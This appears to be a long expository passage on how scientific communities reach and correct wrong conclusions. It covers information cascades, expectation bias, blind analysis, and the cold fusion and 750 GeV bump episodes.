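In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments. By the end of each experiment, the crowd had already corrected much of the mismatch between popularity and quality, and the better songs still seemed to be recovering. Van de Rijt argues that an inferior option can keep its lead only if the next people choose it at least as often as people have so far. Suppose only 15 per cent would choose it if left alone, but by chance 95 per cent of the first group did. If the next people weigh their own preference and the crowd's equally, 55 per cent will choose it. Once this second group is as large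 as the first, the overall share is down to 75 per cent, so only 45 per cent of the people after that will choose it. The share keeps falling towards 15 per cent.

The psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s fit this pattern. Participants said which of three lines matched another line after hearing five to eight actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, which is alarming for such an easy question. But if the actors had been replaced by real participants, almost two-thirds of the next answers would have been right, and a single right answer among the others cut the errors to 9 per cent. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually came out ahead in every trial.

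This is good evidence that copying alone seldom keeps a crowd wrong for long, but it has two limits when applied to scientific claims. First, everyone in the study could see the less popular options, whereas newspapers may report confirmations and ignore failures. Second, van de Rijt counts an option as better if at least half of people would choose it independently. If a shared fault gives most laboratories misleading evidence, a crowd that corrects itself in this way will move towards the wrong answer.

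### Can scientists communicate too much?

People in a cascade go wrong because they can't see one another's evidence. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, modelled scientists who do share their data and found that they could go wrong too. In his model, each scientist tests whichever of two methods currently looks better and shares the results with connected colleagues. Once a scientist gives up on a method, they stop producing evidence about it. If everyone hears about the same unlucky early results, they may all abandon the better method, and nobody will be testing it to discover the mistake. When scientists have fewer connections, someone is more likely to keep testing it.

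For example, suppose doctors know that an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, and a new one really cures 60 per cent. The first group to try the new treatment gives it to ten patients. There is a 17 per cent chance that it cures fewer than five. If it does, and every other group hears the result and keeps using the old treatment, the mistake is permanent. If ten groups had each treated ten patients before comparing notes, the chance that the new treatment cured fewer than half of the 100 patients would be less than 2 per cent.

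Sarita Rosenstock and two colleagues tried the model with a wider range of values and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, for instance because the two methods were nearly equal or the experiments were small. In the treatment example, if the first group had treated 100 patients, it would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of misleading everyone, so hiding its results from the others would have helped little. By this standard, Fleischmann and Pons's effect was an easy problem, because they described it as large, whereas a faint effect that appeared in one cell out of ten would be a hard one.

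In Zollman's model scientists share results, but in *Modelling Epistemic Systems* by Martins (2018) they see only which of two theories their neighbours prefer. Some of them also do experiments, which always favour the right theory. Unless a fairly large share of the scientists experimented, groups that believed the wrong theory survived indefinitely, even when the experimenters paid almost no attention to their colleagues. The right theory was especially hard to establish if it was new and had few supporters. It did much better when newcomers with moderate opinions replaced older scientists who retired.

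These wrong beliefs are harder to overturn than the fragile ones in a cascade, because the scientists in Martins's model count the same opinions repeatedly. People in a cascade understand that most of the crowd is copying, but Martins's scientists treat every look at a neighbour as fresh evidence, even if the neighbour is only echoing them. If they consider a neighbour's opinion 60 per cent reliable, seeing it ten times multiplies their odds that it is right by about 58. Martins describes the model as a very simplified version of science, with no publications and, in its original form, scientists arranged on a square grid. But the same mistake is easy to make outside a model, for example by reading about one laboratory's result in five newspapers and counting each report as separate evidence.

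### What people could see in 1989

How far this applies to science depends on whether scientists see each other's data or only their conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review explains that if everyone could see all the earlier evidence, the group would eventually become almost certain of the right answer. The same is true when people see only decisions, as long as some of them can get arbitrarily strong private evidence. Good experiments can come close to providing it. A laboratory with a sensitive detector and plenty of time can collect enough evidence to outweigh everyone else's opinion, and others will notice when it disagrees with them.

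Published data can still leave out what readers need to know. Readers of Fleischmann and Pons's paper could see the percentages of excess heat, but not whether gas had recombined in the cell. The argument that shared evidence leads to the truth also assumes that people's errors are independent.

For more than five weeks in the spring of 1989, many people had little more than verdicts:

- **Press and television, from 23 March.** Until the paper came out on 10 April, most people had only the claim, a few impressive numbers and whatever they could make out from pictures and faxes.
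- **Announced confirmations, from 10 April.** When Texas A&M announced that it had found excess heat, a chemist who read about it in a newspaper could not see how many cells had failed or how the group had calibrated the others.
- **E-mail, by the middle of April.** Physicists on Douglas Morrison's list were hearing about failed attempts and missing neutrons. E-mail could carry reasons as well as verdicts, but far fewer people received it. This difference in information may have contributed to the early split between regions.
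- **Scientific meetings, from 1 May.** In Baltimore, Nathan Lewis of Caltech went through the possible errors in detail before an audience of physicists. From then on, people at the meetings could question both sides about their measurements.

Even in the weeks before Baltimore, the laboratories did not behave much like people in a cascade. They weren't deciding one after another, since Caltech had a cell running the day after the press conference, before there were any confirmations to copy. In a cascade, a laboratory would also announce heat after finding none. But the groups that announced confirmations had readings that seemed to support them, and Caltech responded to rumours of success elsewhere only by doing more calibration.

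A weaker kind of copying is more plausible. Suppose a group sees what looks like excess heat and puts the odds that it is real at 1 to 10. It would probably spend another week looking for mistakes. If two other laboratories then announce confirmations, and the group considers each announcement three times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not, the odds rise to nearly even. The group might now hold a press conference instead. Everyone else would count its announcement as a third independent confirmation, although the first two had influenced the decision to make it. That influence would be hard to detect afterwards, because the group would have real readings to show.

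People who did no experiments had more reason to rely on other people's conclusions. The clearest case is the state advisory council in Utah, which had no measurements of its own when it voted to accept the work as confirmed. The university had given the council the names of "silent" organisations such as General Electric, but had not told it about the doubts that General Electric's scientists had about their result. Those doubts would have given the council a good reason to postpone the vote.

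## Experiments on how expectations shape the reading of data

Researchers who hear of two confirmations may announce their own result sooner, but they may also read their data differently. An *expectation effect* occurs when what people expect changes what they observe, record or conclude. It can arise when they make observations, choose how to analyse their data, or decide to stop looking for errors. Researchers have run good experiments on observation, but most of the evidence on when people stop looking for errors comes from the history of physics.

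### Observing

In 1963, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published an experiment in which 12 students each trained five rats to run a maze. Half the students believed their rats came from a "maze-bright" strain and half believed theirs were "maze-dull", although the animals did not really differ. The supposedly bright rats did better. *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* uses the experiment as a textbook example of an expectation effect.

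The experiment doesn't show how the effect arose. The students may have misjudged or misrecorded the runs, or they may have handled the "bright" rats more patiently, so that those rats really learned faster. Twelve students is also a small sample, however many runs each recorded. In 1968, the psychologists Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed the early experiments of this kind and argued that many had not clearly established the effect.

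A later experiment ruled out any difference in handling. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes how 157 veterinary students watched two videos of pigs and counted friendly and hostile encounters. Both videos showed the same scene, with one copy mirrored and slightly changed in brightness, but the students believed that one showed pigs from an unusually sociable breed. Although they had no obvious reason to want this result, they counted more friendly encounters and fewer hostile ones when they thought the pigs were sociable.

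People can also make biased mistakes when they write down something clear. In 1978, Rosenthal reviewed 21 psychology studies in which both machines and human observers had recorded the responses. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, about two-thirds of the observers' errors favoured their own hypothesis. How much this distorts the results depends on how many errors people make. If one entry in 100 is wrong, about 0.67 per cent of entries err in favour of the hypothesis and 0.33 per cent against it, a difference that would matter only in a search for a very small effect.

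The most useful evidence comes from medicine, where the observers are professionals. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same patients, one knowing who had received the treatment and the other not. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports the results for outcomes that require judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors produced odds ratios 0.64 times those of blinded assessors. If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 50 per cent, unblinded ones would typically put the cut at 68 per cent. The margin of error was wide, from almost no bias (0.96) to a very large one (0.43), but the bias went the same way for outcomes measured on a scale and for the time until an event.

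Comparisons between different trials give weaker evidence of bias. When reviewers pooled objective and subjective outcomes, trials with and without blinded assessors gave nearly the same results. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no effect of unblinded assessors on estimates of harm, even for subjective outcomes. Assessors may have stronger hopes about a drug's benefits than about its side effects. Comparisons within trials isolate the assessor's expectations better, because both sets of assessors judge the same patients. But few trials use two sets of assessors, and those that do may be the ones whose organisers were already worried about bias.

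### Choosing an analysis

Even when everyone agrees on the observations, they have to decide which data to leave out, what to correct for and which statistical method to use. Several research groups have tested how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data:

- Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds than for light-skinned players (0.89 times) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine did not.
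- Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams brain scans of people deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams said yes or no to nine predictions about brain activity. One prediction got a yes from 84 per cent of teams and three got a yes from about 6 per cent, but the other five got between 21 and 37 per cent.
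- Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Same Data, Different Analysts*, recruited 174 teams of ecologists. Some analysed whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more nestmates, and their answers ranged from a large reduction to almost none, with a few in the opposite direction. Others looked at whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Most of them found little effect, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other.
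- Breznau and colleagues, in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significant and negative, 17 per cent were significant and positive, and 58 per cent were not significant.

Sorting results by significance can make the disagreement look larger than it is. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90 per cent of the immigration estimates were within 0.037 of zero on a standardised scale. Most teams had therefore found almost no effect and disagreed about whether it was exactly zero. This is a good reason not to call the results wildly different, but the significant positive and significant negative estimates can't all be right, so some teams'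 margins of error must have been too small. Each team calculated its margin as if its own method were the only reasonable one.

Teams may also have answered different questions. Sociologists who re-examined the red-card study found four interpretations of its research question, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, which reports a similar experiment in epidemiology. In that experiment, only two analysts chose one particular statistical model, and both worked at the same institute. Habit can therefore make analysts agree, just as using the same type of neutron counter can.

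When teams' answers vary widely, we should trust any one team's result less than its margin of error suggests. The variation doesn't show that the analysts found what they expected, since they could have differed in skill, training or their reading of the question. Some teams probably made mistakes, so we shouldn't treat all the answers as equally good.

Breznau and colleagues had asked the analysts about their prior beliefs, and at first found that these explained very little of the variation in results. More than 95 per cent of it remained unexplained even after they accounted for the teams' recorded choices. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Borjas and Breznau re-examined 71 of the teams and compared them by their views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured more immigration tended to find that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes,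 and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative effects, largely because the two groups set up their statistical models differently.

These two findings are compatible, because a modest difference between groups can be real while explaining little of the variation between individual teams. But political views were not randomly assigned, and people with different views may also differ in their training. Views on immigration policy are also not quite the same as an expectation about the answer.

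In a search for a faint signal, small biases in each choice can add up. Physicists usually apply a series of *cuts*, rules for discarding events that look like background. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, imagine 2,500 background events and ten cuts that should each keep 90 per cent of them, leaving about 872. If the experimenters choose each cut while watching the signal region, and each choice keeps 1 per cent more events there than it should, about 963 will remain. The extra 91 events are about three times the typical chance fluctuation, so they would look like decent evidence of a new effect. Klein and Roodman add that it would take some effort to bias every cut by this much.

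### Deciding when to stop looking for errors

An experimenter can make only correct changes and still get a biased result. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 cells that produce no excess heat, and calibration errors make half of them read 5 per cent too high and half 5 per cent too low. These errors cancel out in the average. A cell that seems to lose energy is obviously wrong, so the team investigates the 50 low readings and correctly fixes 40 of them. If it accepts the 50 high readings because it was hoping for excess heat, the average for all the cells becomes an excess of 2 per cent.

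The most famous example of this bias is the measurement of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan measured it by tracking charged oil drops between two metal plates, and his final value, published in 1917, was 0.6 per cent too low. Feynman (1974) told Caltech's graduating students in *Cargo Cult Science* that each later measurement was a little higher than the one before, until physicists settled on the right number. He thought people who got a result well above Millikan's searched for a mistake, while those whose results were close to his "didn't look so hard".

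The published values don't rise so gradually. These are the measurements up to 1937 collected in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), leaving out reviews of other people's work:

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.592 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.599 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.603 |
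| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.603 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.602 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.603 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.607 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.585 |
| 1937 | Von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.600 |

The modern value is 1.602. The first new measurement agreed with Millikan's, the second was about two-thirds of the way from his value to the modern one, and the third was slightly above the modern value. Later results fell on both sides of it. The list covers only the papers its compiler could find, so it may be incomplete, but the values look more like a jump than a slow climb.

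Feynman was partly right about how people treated high values. In a 1929 review of physical constants, Raymond Birge left out Bäcklin's higher figure, arguing that such pioneering work probably contained unknown errors and that including it would make the average "suspiciously high". Feynman described this kind of reasoning, but he attributed it to experimenters, and Birge was acting as a reviewer.

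Millikan's original mistake was an ordinary systematic error. According to NIST, the US standards institute, he used a value for the viscosity of air that came mostly from one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error. Anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with the same viscosity would have got the same wrong value for the electron's charge, even without any bias. The X-ray method did not depend on viscosity, so it could expose the error. Physicists then recalculated Millikan's result with the correct viscosity, and it agreed with the newer results.

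Another case gives stronger grounds for suspecting that one laboratory influenced another. In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured *g*, a number that relates the magnetism of electrons to their rotation. Their theory predicted 1, and they got 1.02, give or take 0.10. The correct value is about 2. According to Jeng, the American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about their result, he repeated the experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. We can't know what Barnett changed, but his new results were further from the correct value and closer to Einstein's.

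### The speed of light and modern particle physics

Measurements of the speed of light also clustered around a wrong value. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, reports that the last experiment Albert Michelson planned, which colleagues finished and published in 1935, gave 299,774 kilometres a second. Over the next six years, physicists using different equipment got 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. Birge recommended 299,776, give or take 4. But radar operators in the Second World War found that this figure gave slightly wrong distances, and by 1950 new measurements had put the speed at about 299,793, which differed from Birge's figure by about four times his margin of error.

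In 1957, Birge noted that eight earlier results, from six investigators using four methods, agreed with one another about twice as well as their margins of error would predict. He thought this was because experimenters look for errors until their result is close to the accepted value, then stop.

This is plausible, but some of the agreement came later. Two of the values were first published as 299,764 and 299,768, and a correction Birge suggested for the speed of light in air moved them closer to Michelson's. Birge had also made the error in Michelson's experiment look smaller by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. If we use the spread of all the observations instead, the modern value is about 1.3 standard deviations from Michelson's, which isn't surprising. So some of the later jump came from overconfidence about the old value, whatever made the experimenters agree on it.

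Overconfidence is common even without a bandwagon. The blog Overcoming Bias summarises a 1986 study by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff of 306 estimates of particle properties. About 7 per cent of the correct values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 per cent of them. Measurements of another quantity they studied, the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, showed the opposite problem. Everyone knew that the ratio should equal one, and Jeng reports that the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of being so close to one, given their stated errors.

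Klein and Roodman tested for bandwagons more directly. They compared about 80 past measurements of four quantities in particle physics, such as the average lifetime of a neutron, with the values accepted when the measurements were made and with those accepted in 2004. They measured disagreement with chi-squared, a statistic that should be about 83 here if the stated errors are right. It was 250 for the 2004 values but only 131 for the earlier ones, so the measurements tended to agree better with what people believed at the time.

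Klein and Roodman acknowledge that a common fault in shared techniques could have produced the same pattern. They also picked the four quantities themselves. The experimenters may have leaned towards the accepted values, but 131 is still well above 83, which suggests that they regularly published results that disagreed with those values.

### How blind analysis works

Particle physicists now often use *blind analysis*, which means completing an analysis before looking at the answer. Frank Dunnington used an early version in the 1930s to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He needed to know an angle inside the apparatus to calculate the ratio. According to Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Dunnington asked a machinist to make the angle about 340 degrees, and did not measure the angle exactly until everything else was ready.

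To measure a single number, a modern team might work like this:

1. A computer picks a secret number and adds it to the result. If the real answer is 299,793 and the secret number is 37, the team sees 299,830.
2. The team decides which data to use, makes its corrections and estimates its margin of error. It can see that a correction changes the result by 5, but not whether this brings it closer to the accepted value.
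3. Colleagues review the work and ask for more checks while the result is still hidden.
4. The team agrees to accept whatever comes out, and only then removes the secret number.

Some programs also randomly reverse the sign of the result, so nobody knows whether a correction has pushed the real answer up or down. The KTeV experiment, which measured a subtle difference between matter and antimatter, used this method, and its researchers uncovered the answer only a week before announcing it.

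A search for rare events needs a different method, in which the team hides the part of the data where the events should appear, uses the rest to choose its criteria for selecting events, estimates how much background to expect, and then opens the hidden part. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) adds that if the team used some early data to design the analysis, it must leave those data out of a fully blind result.

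Researchers on large experiments can hide the answer from themselves at several levels. When physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, an outsider secretly changed the speed of the clock that timed their data. Six groups then analysed the data, each with its own secret shift. They removed those shifts to compare their results with one another, and learned the clock's true speed only after deciding to publish. This stopped them adjusting their results to match their colleagues' work or earlier experiments.

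### What blinding can and can't fix

A search for free quarks, particles with a third of an electron's charge, provides striking evidence that blind analysis helps. William Fairbank's group measured tiny metal spheres and reported charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly as expected for quarks. Other laboratories found nothing. The group then repeated its complicated calculations with a secret offset in the data. Jeng reports that this gave charges of +0.189 and +0.253, which fit neither quarks nor any other major theory.

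Blinding removed the impressive agreement but did not produce a sensible answer, so something else was probably wrong with the measurement. This is also a single case, and physicists haven't compared large numbers of blind and open analyses of the same data, as Hróbjartsson did with medical assessors.

Klein and Roodman state that blinding removes only the experimenter's bias, not faults in instruments or methods. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) had to correct their timing for instrument faults, which they discovered after reporting an anomaly and which blinding would not have fixed.

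In a cold fusion experiment, a colleague could have filled some cells with heavy water and others with ordinary water, and kept the labels secret until the team had finished its calibrations and decided which runs to discard. This would have stopped the team from checking one kind of cell more carefully than the other. But the heavy-water cells would still have seemed hotter if stray voltages raised thermometer readings more in heavy water.

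Blinding can also make surprises harder to notice. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that it happened less than about once in a million times, so the team concentrated on reducing the background. Then it heard that CERN had seen the decay about once in 10,000 times, checked its own data and found a signal it could have seen on the first day. Exploring part of the data openly would avoid this problem. Blinding is harder when nobody knows where a new effect should appear, because there is no obvious region to hide. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias.

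### Do these results apply to experts in a race?

Students who count pigs' encounters have little at stake, while a laboratory in a race may gain fame or funding from a positive result. Born finds this worrying, but knows of no systematic research on whether people who want a result more strongly are more biased. One hint comes from an experiment on laying hens, in which students with stronger opinions about organic farming showed more bias when they judged the birds' welfare. Scientists in a race also have rivals who would gain from exposing their mistakes, which could reduce their bias.

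There is also little reason to assume that expertise protects people. The medical assessors were professionals, and so were the early astronomers who drew Saturn with two large moons instead of a ring after reading Galileo's first reports. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* looked at laboratories that tried to repeat an experiment on whether facial expressions affect emotions. Researchers with stronger publication records got much the same results as novices. This is weak evidence about expectation effects because the study measured the researchers' experience, not their expectations.

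How much expectations distort a reading probably depends more on the task than on the person. It is harder to misread a digital thermometer than to misjudge whether a pig is being friendly, so the experiments on observation are weak evidence about claims of excess heat. They are more relevant to someone deciding by eye whether a faint peak is real. The experiments with many analysts are closer to calorimetry, where groups had to choose a calibration method and a baseline, and decide which cells to count as having worked. But those analysts usually had weeks or months and no prize for a particular answer, so the experiments can't show how much a race would have affected their results.

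In 1989, decisions about when to stop testing probably left the most room for bias. Proponents could explain away a failed cell, for example by blaming the palladium, and try another, but call the press when a cell seemed hot. Sceptics could make the opposite mistake by searching for faults only when they saw heat. At Caltech, Gordon Miskelly recalibrated after each rumour of success, which was a partial safeguard because it made him recheck a null result.

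## What publication records show about research races and sudden booms

Publication records cover thousands of scientists who took part in real research races, under pressure that experiments with volunteers can't reproduce. Researchers have used these records to study how sudden booms in research grow and collapse, and whether competition makes the work worse.

An *information epidemic* is a sudden rise in publications set off by one or a few papers. In *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, Ackermann (2006), a librarian at Radford University, compared two failed epidemics, one on cold fusion and one on polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be just contaminated water. Ackermann took the cold fusion papers from Dieter Britz's bibliography, which Morrison had also used, and built a polywater bibliography from older reviews and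 lists.

| | Polywater | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the peak | 55 | 246 |
| Peak year | 132 (1970) | 320 (1990) |
| One year later | 129 | 177 |
| Two years later | 56 | 96 |
| Three years later | 13 | 96 |
| Four years later | 5 | 65 |

Polywater caught on slowly. The first papers came out in Russian in 1962, but only 17 items appeared in the first five years, and the boom began after an American group reported in 1969 that it had confirmed the discovery. Cold fusion boomed at once and then faded more slowly than polywater. People were still publishing on it in 2001, the last year Ackermann counted, to cover 13 years of each subject.

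Cold fusion publications peaked the year after the government panel had judged the evidence unconvincing. Papers take months to appear, and many of these were negative, as Morrison's count showed. Publication counts therefore show how much attention the claim got, but are a poor guide to how many scientists believed it.

From earlier studies, Ackermann collected six possible signs of a failed information epidemic and checked them against the two cases:

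- **One or a few founding papers.** Both cases had them, but Ackermann calls this sign "almost tautological", since something has to start the boom.
- **A rapid rise and fall in the number of authors.** Both cases showed this.
- **Several disciplines.** Both cases had authors from several fields, though Ackermann had no measurements from ordinary research to compare them with.
- **A rapid rise and fall in the number of publications.** This was the best-supported sign.
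- **Mostly short papers in fast journals.** These journals narrowly led in three of polywater's 13 years and never did for cold fusion. Ackermann thought the sign might still be useful in the early years of a boom.
- **More authors per paper.** Neither case showed a consistent increase.

The second and fourth signs moved together so closely that Ackermann suggested using only one of them. The third also looks weaker if we examine cold fusion year by year, because the papers were spread across many fields at first but soon became increasingly concentrated in one. Among papers in the journals Ackermann analysed, the share in nuclear science and technology journals rose from 16 per cent in 1989 to 49 per cent in 1990 and 76 per cent in 2001. The share in general science journals such as *Nature* fell from 18 per cent in 1989 to 5 per cent in 1990.

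That leaves the rise and fall in publications, which Ackermann compared with the slow growth of scientific publishing as a whole. A successful boom would also outpace that growth, so only the fall separates failed booms from successful ones, and it comes too late to warn anybody. Someone who wanted to know in 1969 whether polywater was real would have needed a sign that differed between true and false discoveries while publications on both were still increasing.

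### Who writes papers with whom

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, did compare a failed field with successful ones. They mapped who had written papers together in cold fusion and in seven other fields, including string theory, carbon nanotubes and H5N1 bird flu. Bettencourt and Kaiser's *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008), a project report on the same eight fields, gives the details. Two authors count as linked if they have ever published together in the field, and as a field grows, the number of links follows a simple rule:

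links = A × (authors)^α

Here A is a constant for each field. If the exponent α is 1, the average number of links per author stays the same as the field grows, and if α is more than 1, it rises. Research on cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had an exponent of 1.38, so each doubling of its authors raised the links per author by 30 per cent. For cold fusion the exponent was 0.99, give or take 0.02, and links per author stayed the same. In the successful fields, but not in cold fusion, small groups of collaborators eventually joined into one large network that included most authors.

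Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that researchers can work together easily once they share concepts and methods, which cold fusion never supplied. That is plausible, but the exponent doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones very well. Bird flu research scored only 1.05, although the virus is real. Before 1994, quantum computing grew a little without becoming better connected, so at that stage it would have looked like cold fusion. Theorists can also share methods productively without knowing whether the thing they study exists. Research on cosmic strings, hypothetical defects in space that nobody had observed, scored 1.21.

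The rejection of cold fusion may itself have kept the network fragmented. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers create many of the links by moving between laboratories every few years, and few young scientists would have risked their careers on cold fusion after 1989. The data were also missing papers, and therefore links. The project found 871 cold fusion publications up to 2005, while Britz's bibliography had 1,309 by 2001.

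The study's biggest limitation is that it includes only one failed field, although its abstract draws a conclusion about "pathological fields" in general. The authors were more careful in their 2008 report, writing that forming a large network is probably necessary for a breakthrough but doesn't prove there has been one. A follow-up, Bettencourt and Kaiser's *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), covered nine fields but left out cold fusion and added no other failed field.

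### The 750 GeV bump

On 15 December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva presented a hint of a new particle. The collider smashes protons together, and two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record what comes out. A heavy particle might decay into two photons (particles of light), whose combined energy would reveal its mass. On a graph of the number of photon pairs at each energy, such a particle should appear as a bump on a smoothly falling curve. The ATLAS and CMS teams both saw a small bump at around 750 GeV (billion electronvolts), equivalent to about 800 times the mass of a proton.

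The ATLAS team's paper, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), put the excess at 3.9 standard deviations. At a mass and width chosen in advance, chance would produce an upward bump this large about once in 20,000 times. But the team searched from 200 to 2,000 GeV for bumps of many different widths, and would have been just as interested in one at 500 or 1,200 GeV as in one at 750. Assuming a narrow bump reduced the excess to 2.9 standard deviations.

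Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. To correct for it, the ATLAS team simulated a large number of experiments in which there was no new particle, and searched each one for its most impressive bump anywhere in the range. It then counted how often chance alone produced something at least as striking as the real one. The corrected significance was 2.1 standard deviations, or a probability of about 1 in 56. (Counting dips as well as bumps doubles both probabilities, which is why some accounts give higher ones.)

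The correction multiplied the probability by about 370, as if the team had looked in 370 separate places. The same arithmetic applies when many teams test a false claim, with each place on the curve corresponding to a laboratory.

Some physicists thought the corrected figure understated the evidence. A theorist who blogged as Jester argued in *After the hangover* (2016) that it ignored the agreement between the two detectors, and between the new data and older runs. Together these gave an excess of 4.4 standard deviations before correction. Applying the same factor of 370 to that figure gives a probability of roughly 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 56.

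But the correction covers only one kind of search. A commenter on Jester's post, apparently one of the experimenters, pointed out that the collider teams had published more than 1,000 other distributions in which a bump could have appeared. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of producing a bump this striking, we would expect about two such bumps. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody knows exactly how many of those searches were comparable, but it makes the bump look much less surprising.

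A fault in the analysis was another possibility. *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (2016) argued that the excess looked smaller with a more flexible curve for the background. Other physicists then tried several curves and got significances close to those ATLAS had reported. The ATLAS team had checked the photon measurements near 750 GeV and found no problem.

By August 2016, the ATLAS team had nearly five times as many collisions to analyse. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so if the bump had been real, its significance should have risen from 3.9 standard deviations to more than 8. Instead, the new data from both detectors showed no excess. The bump was most likely a chance fluctuation.

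This makes the episode a useful contrast with cold fusion. A chance fluctuation, unlike a systematic error, shrinks as data accumulate, and both teams knew months in advance roughly when they would have enough data to check for one.

### A model of the rush

Theorists began posting papers about the bump before the new data arrived. Physics World's *Theorizing about the LHC's 750 GeV bump* (2016) reported in April that there were already more than 250, and by the end of July there were about 500. Physical Review Letters took informal advice and published four, each with a different explanation.

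Particle physicists call this kind of rush "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, tried to predict its course from two assumptions: that interest in a topic fades, and that people gradually run out of new ideas about it. The number of papers on a given day is random, but its average falls over time. In one version the average falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the announcement, so:

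expected total after T days = a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

If a is 50, for example, we expect 50 papers on the first day, 25 on the second and 5 on the tenth. The total reaches about 146 after 10 days and 259 after 100. After that, each doubling of the time adds only about 35 papers. In a second version, interest falls exponentially and the total levels off completely. Backović also added a parameter that stretches or compresses time, partly to allow for weekends and holidays.

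With two adjustable numbers, both versions fitted nine episodes in particle physics and astronomy fairly well. The episodes included claims that experimenters later withdrew and one purely theoretical idea. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because each point on the curve includes all the earlier papers, so the curve can only go up. Many other formulas that rise quickly and then flatten would also fit.

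In a harder test, Backović used the first 50 days of data to forecast 271 ± 33 papers on the 750 GeV bump by 1 June 2016 and 304 ± 34 by 1 September. The actual total had reached about 500 before the end of July. Different counting methods may explain some of the gap, but it is too large for them to explain all of it.

Backović made the forecast assuming there would be no important announcements in the meantime, but in March both teams presented updated results that slightly strengthened the excess. Backović also left out the possibility that papers inspire further papers, on the grounds that such effects tend not to last. If theorists were responding to one another as well as to the data, the model would predict too few papers. We can't tell from the forecast's failure which explanation is right, but the failure weakens the case that fading interest in a single piece of news is enough to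 explain the boom.

### Did the theorists believe in it?

Physicists can write papers about a possible particle without believing that it exists. In a 2016 talk, McCullough, a theorist who had written about the 750 GeV bump, listed a statistical fluctuation as the first explanation, and wrote on a later slide that physicists "would be crazy to ignore this one". Alessandro Strumia concluded in the review *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess* (2016) that the excess "could be everything, including nothing". Strumia later added a note calling the whole discussion a "disproportionate amplification of a quantum fluctuation".

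We can check whether the bet was reasonable using *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess* (Fowlie, 2016), which calculates how much the ATLAS data should have changed people's odds. At its peak, the likelihood ratio was about 7.7 in favour of a new particle. This is far weaker than "1 in 20,000" suggests, because a theory that allows a particle of almost any mass gives a low probability to a bump at one particular mass. With the 2016 data, the ratio fell to 0.7, slightly against the particle.

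A theorist who began with odds of 1 to 100 would therefore have reached a probability of about 7 per cent. At that probability, spending a few weeks on the bump makes sense if an early paper on a real particle would be worth more than about 14 times whatever else the theorist could have written. Many would have thought it was, because physicists had spent decades looking for something that their standard theory did not predict, and Scientific American's *Is particle physics about to crack wide open* described widespread pessimism about finding it. The papers could also help experimenters decide what to look for. Strumia's review, for instance, predicted that a real particle should show up in other decays and be accompanied by additional charged particles.

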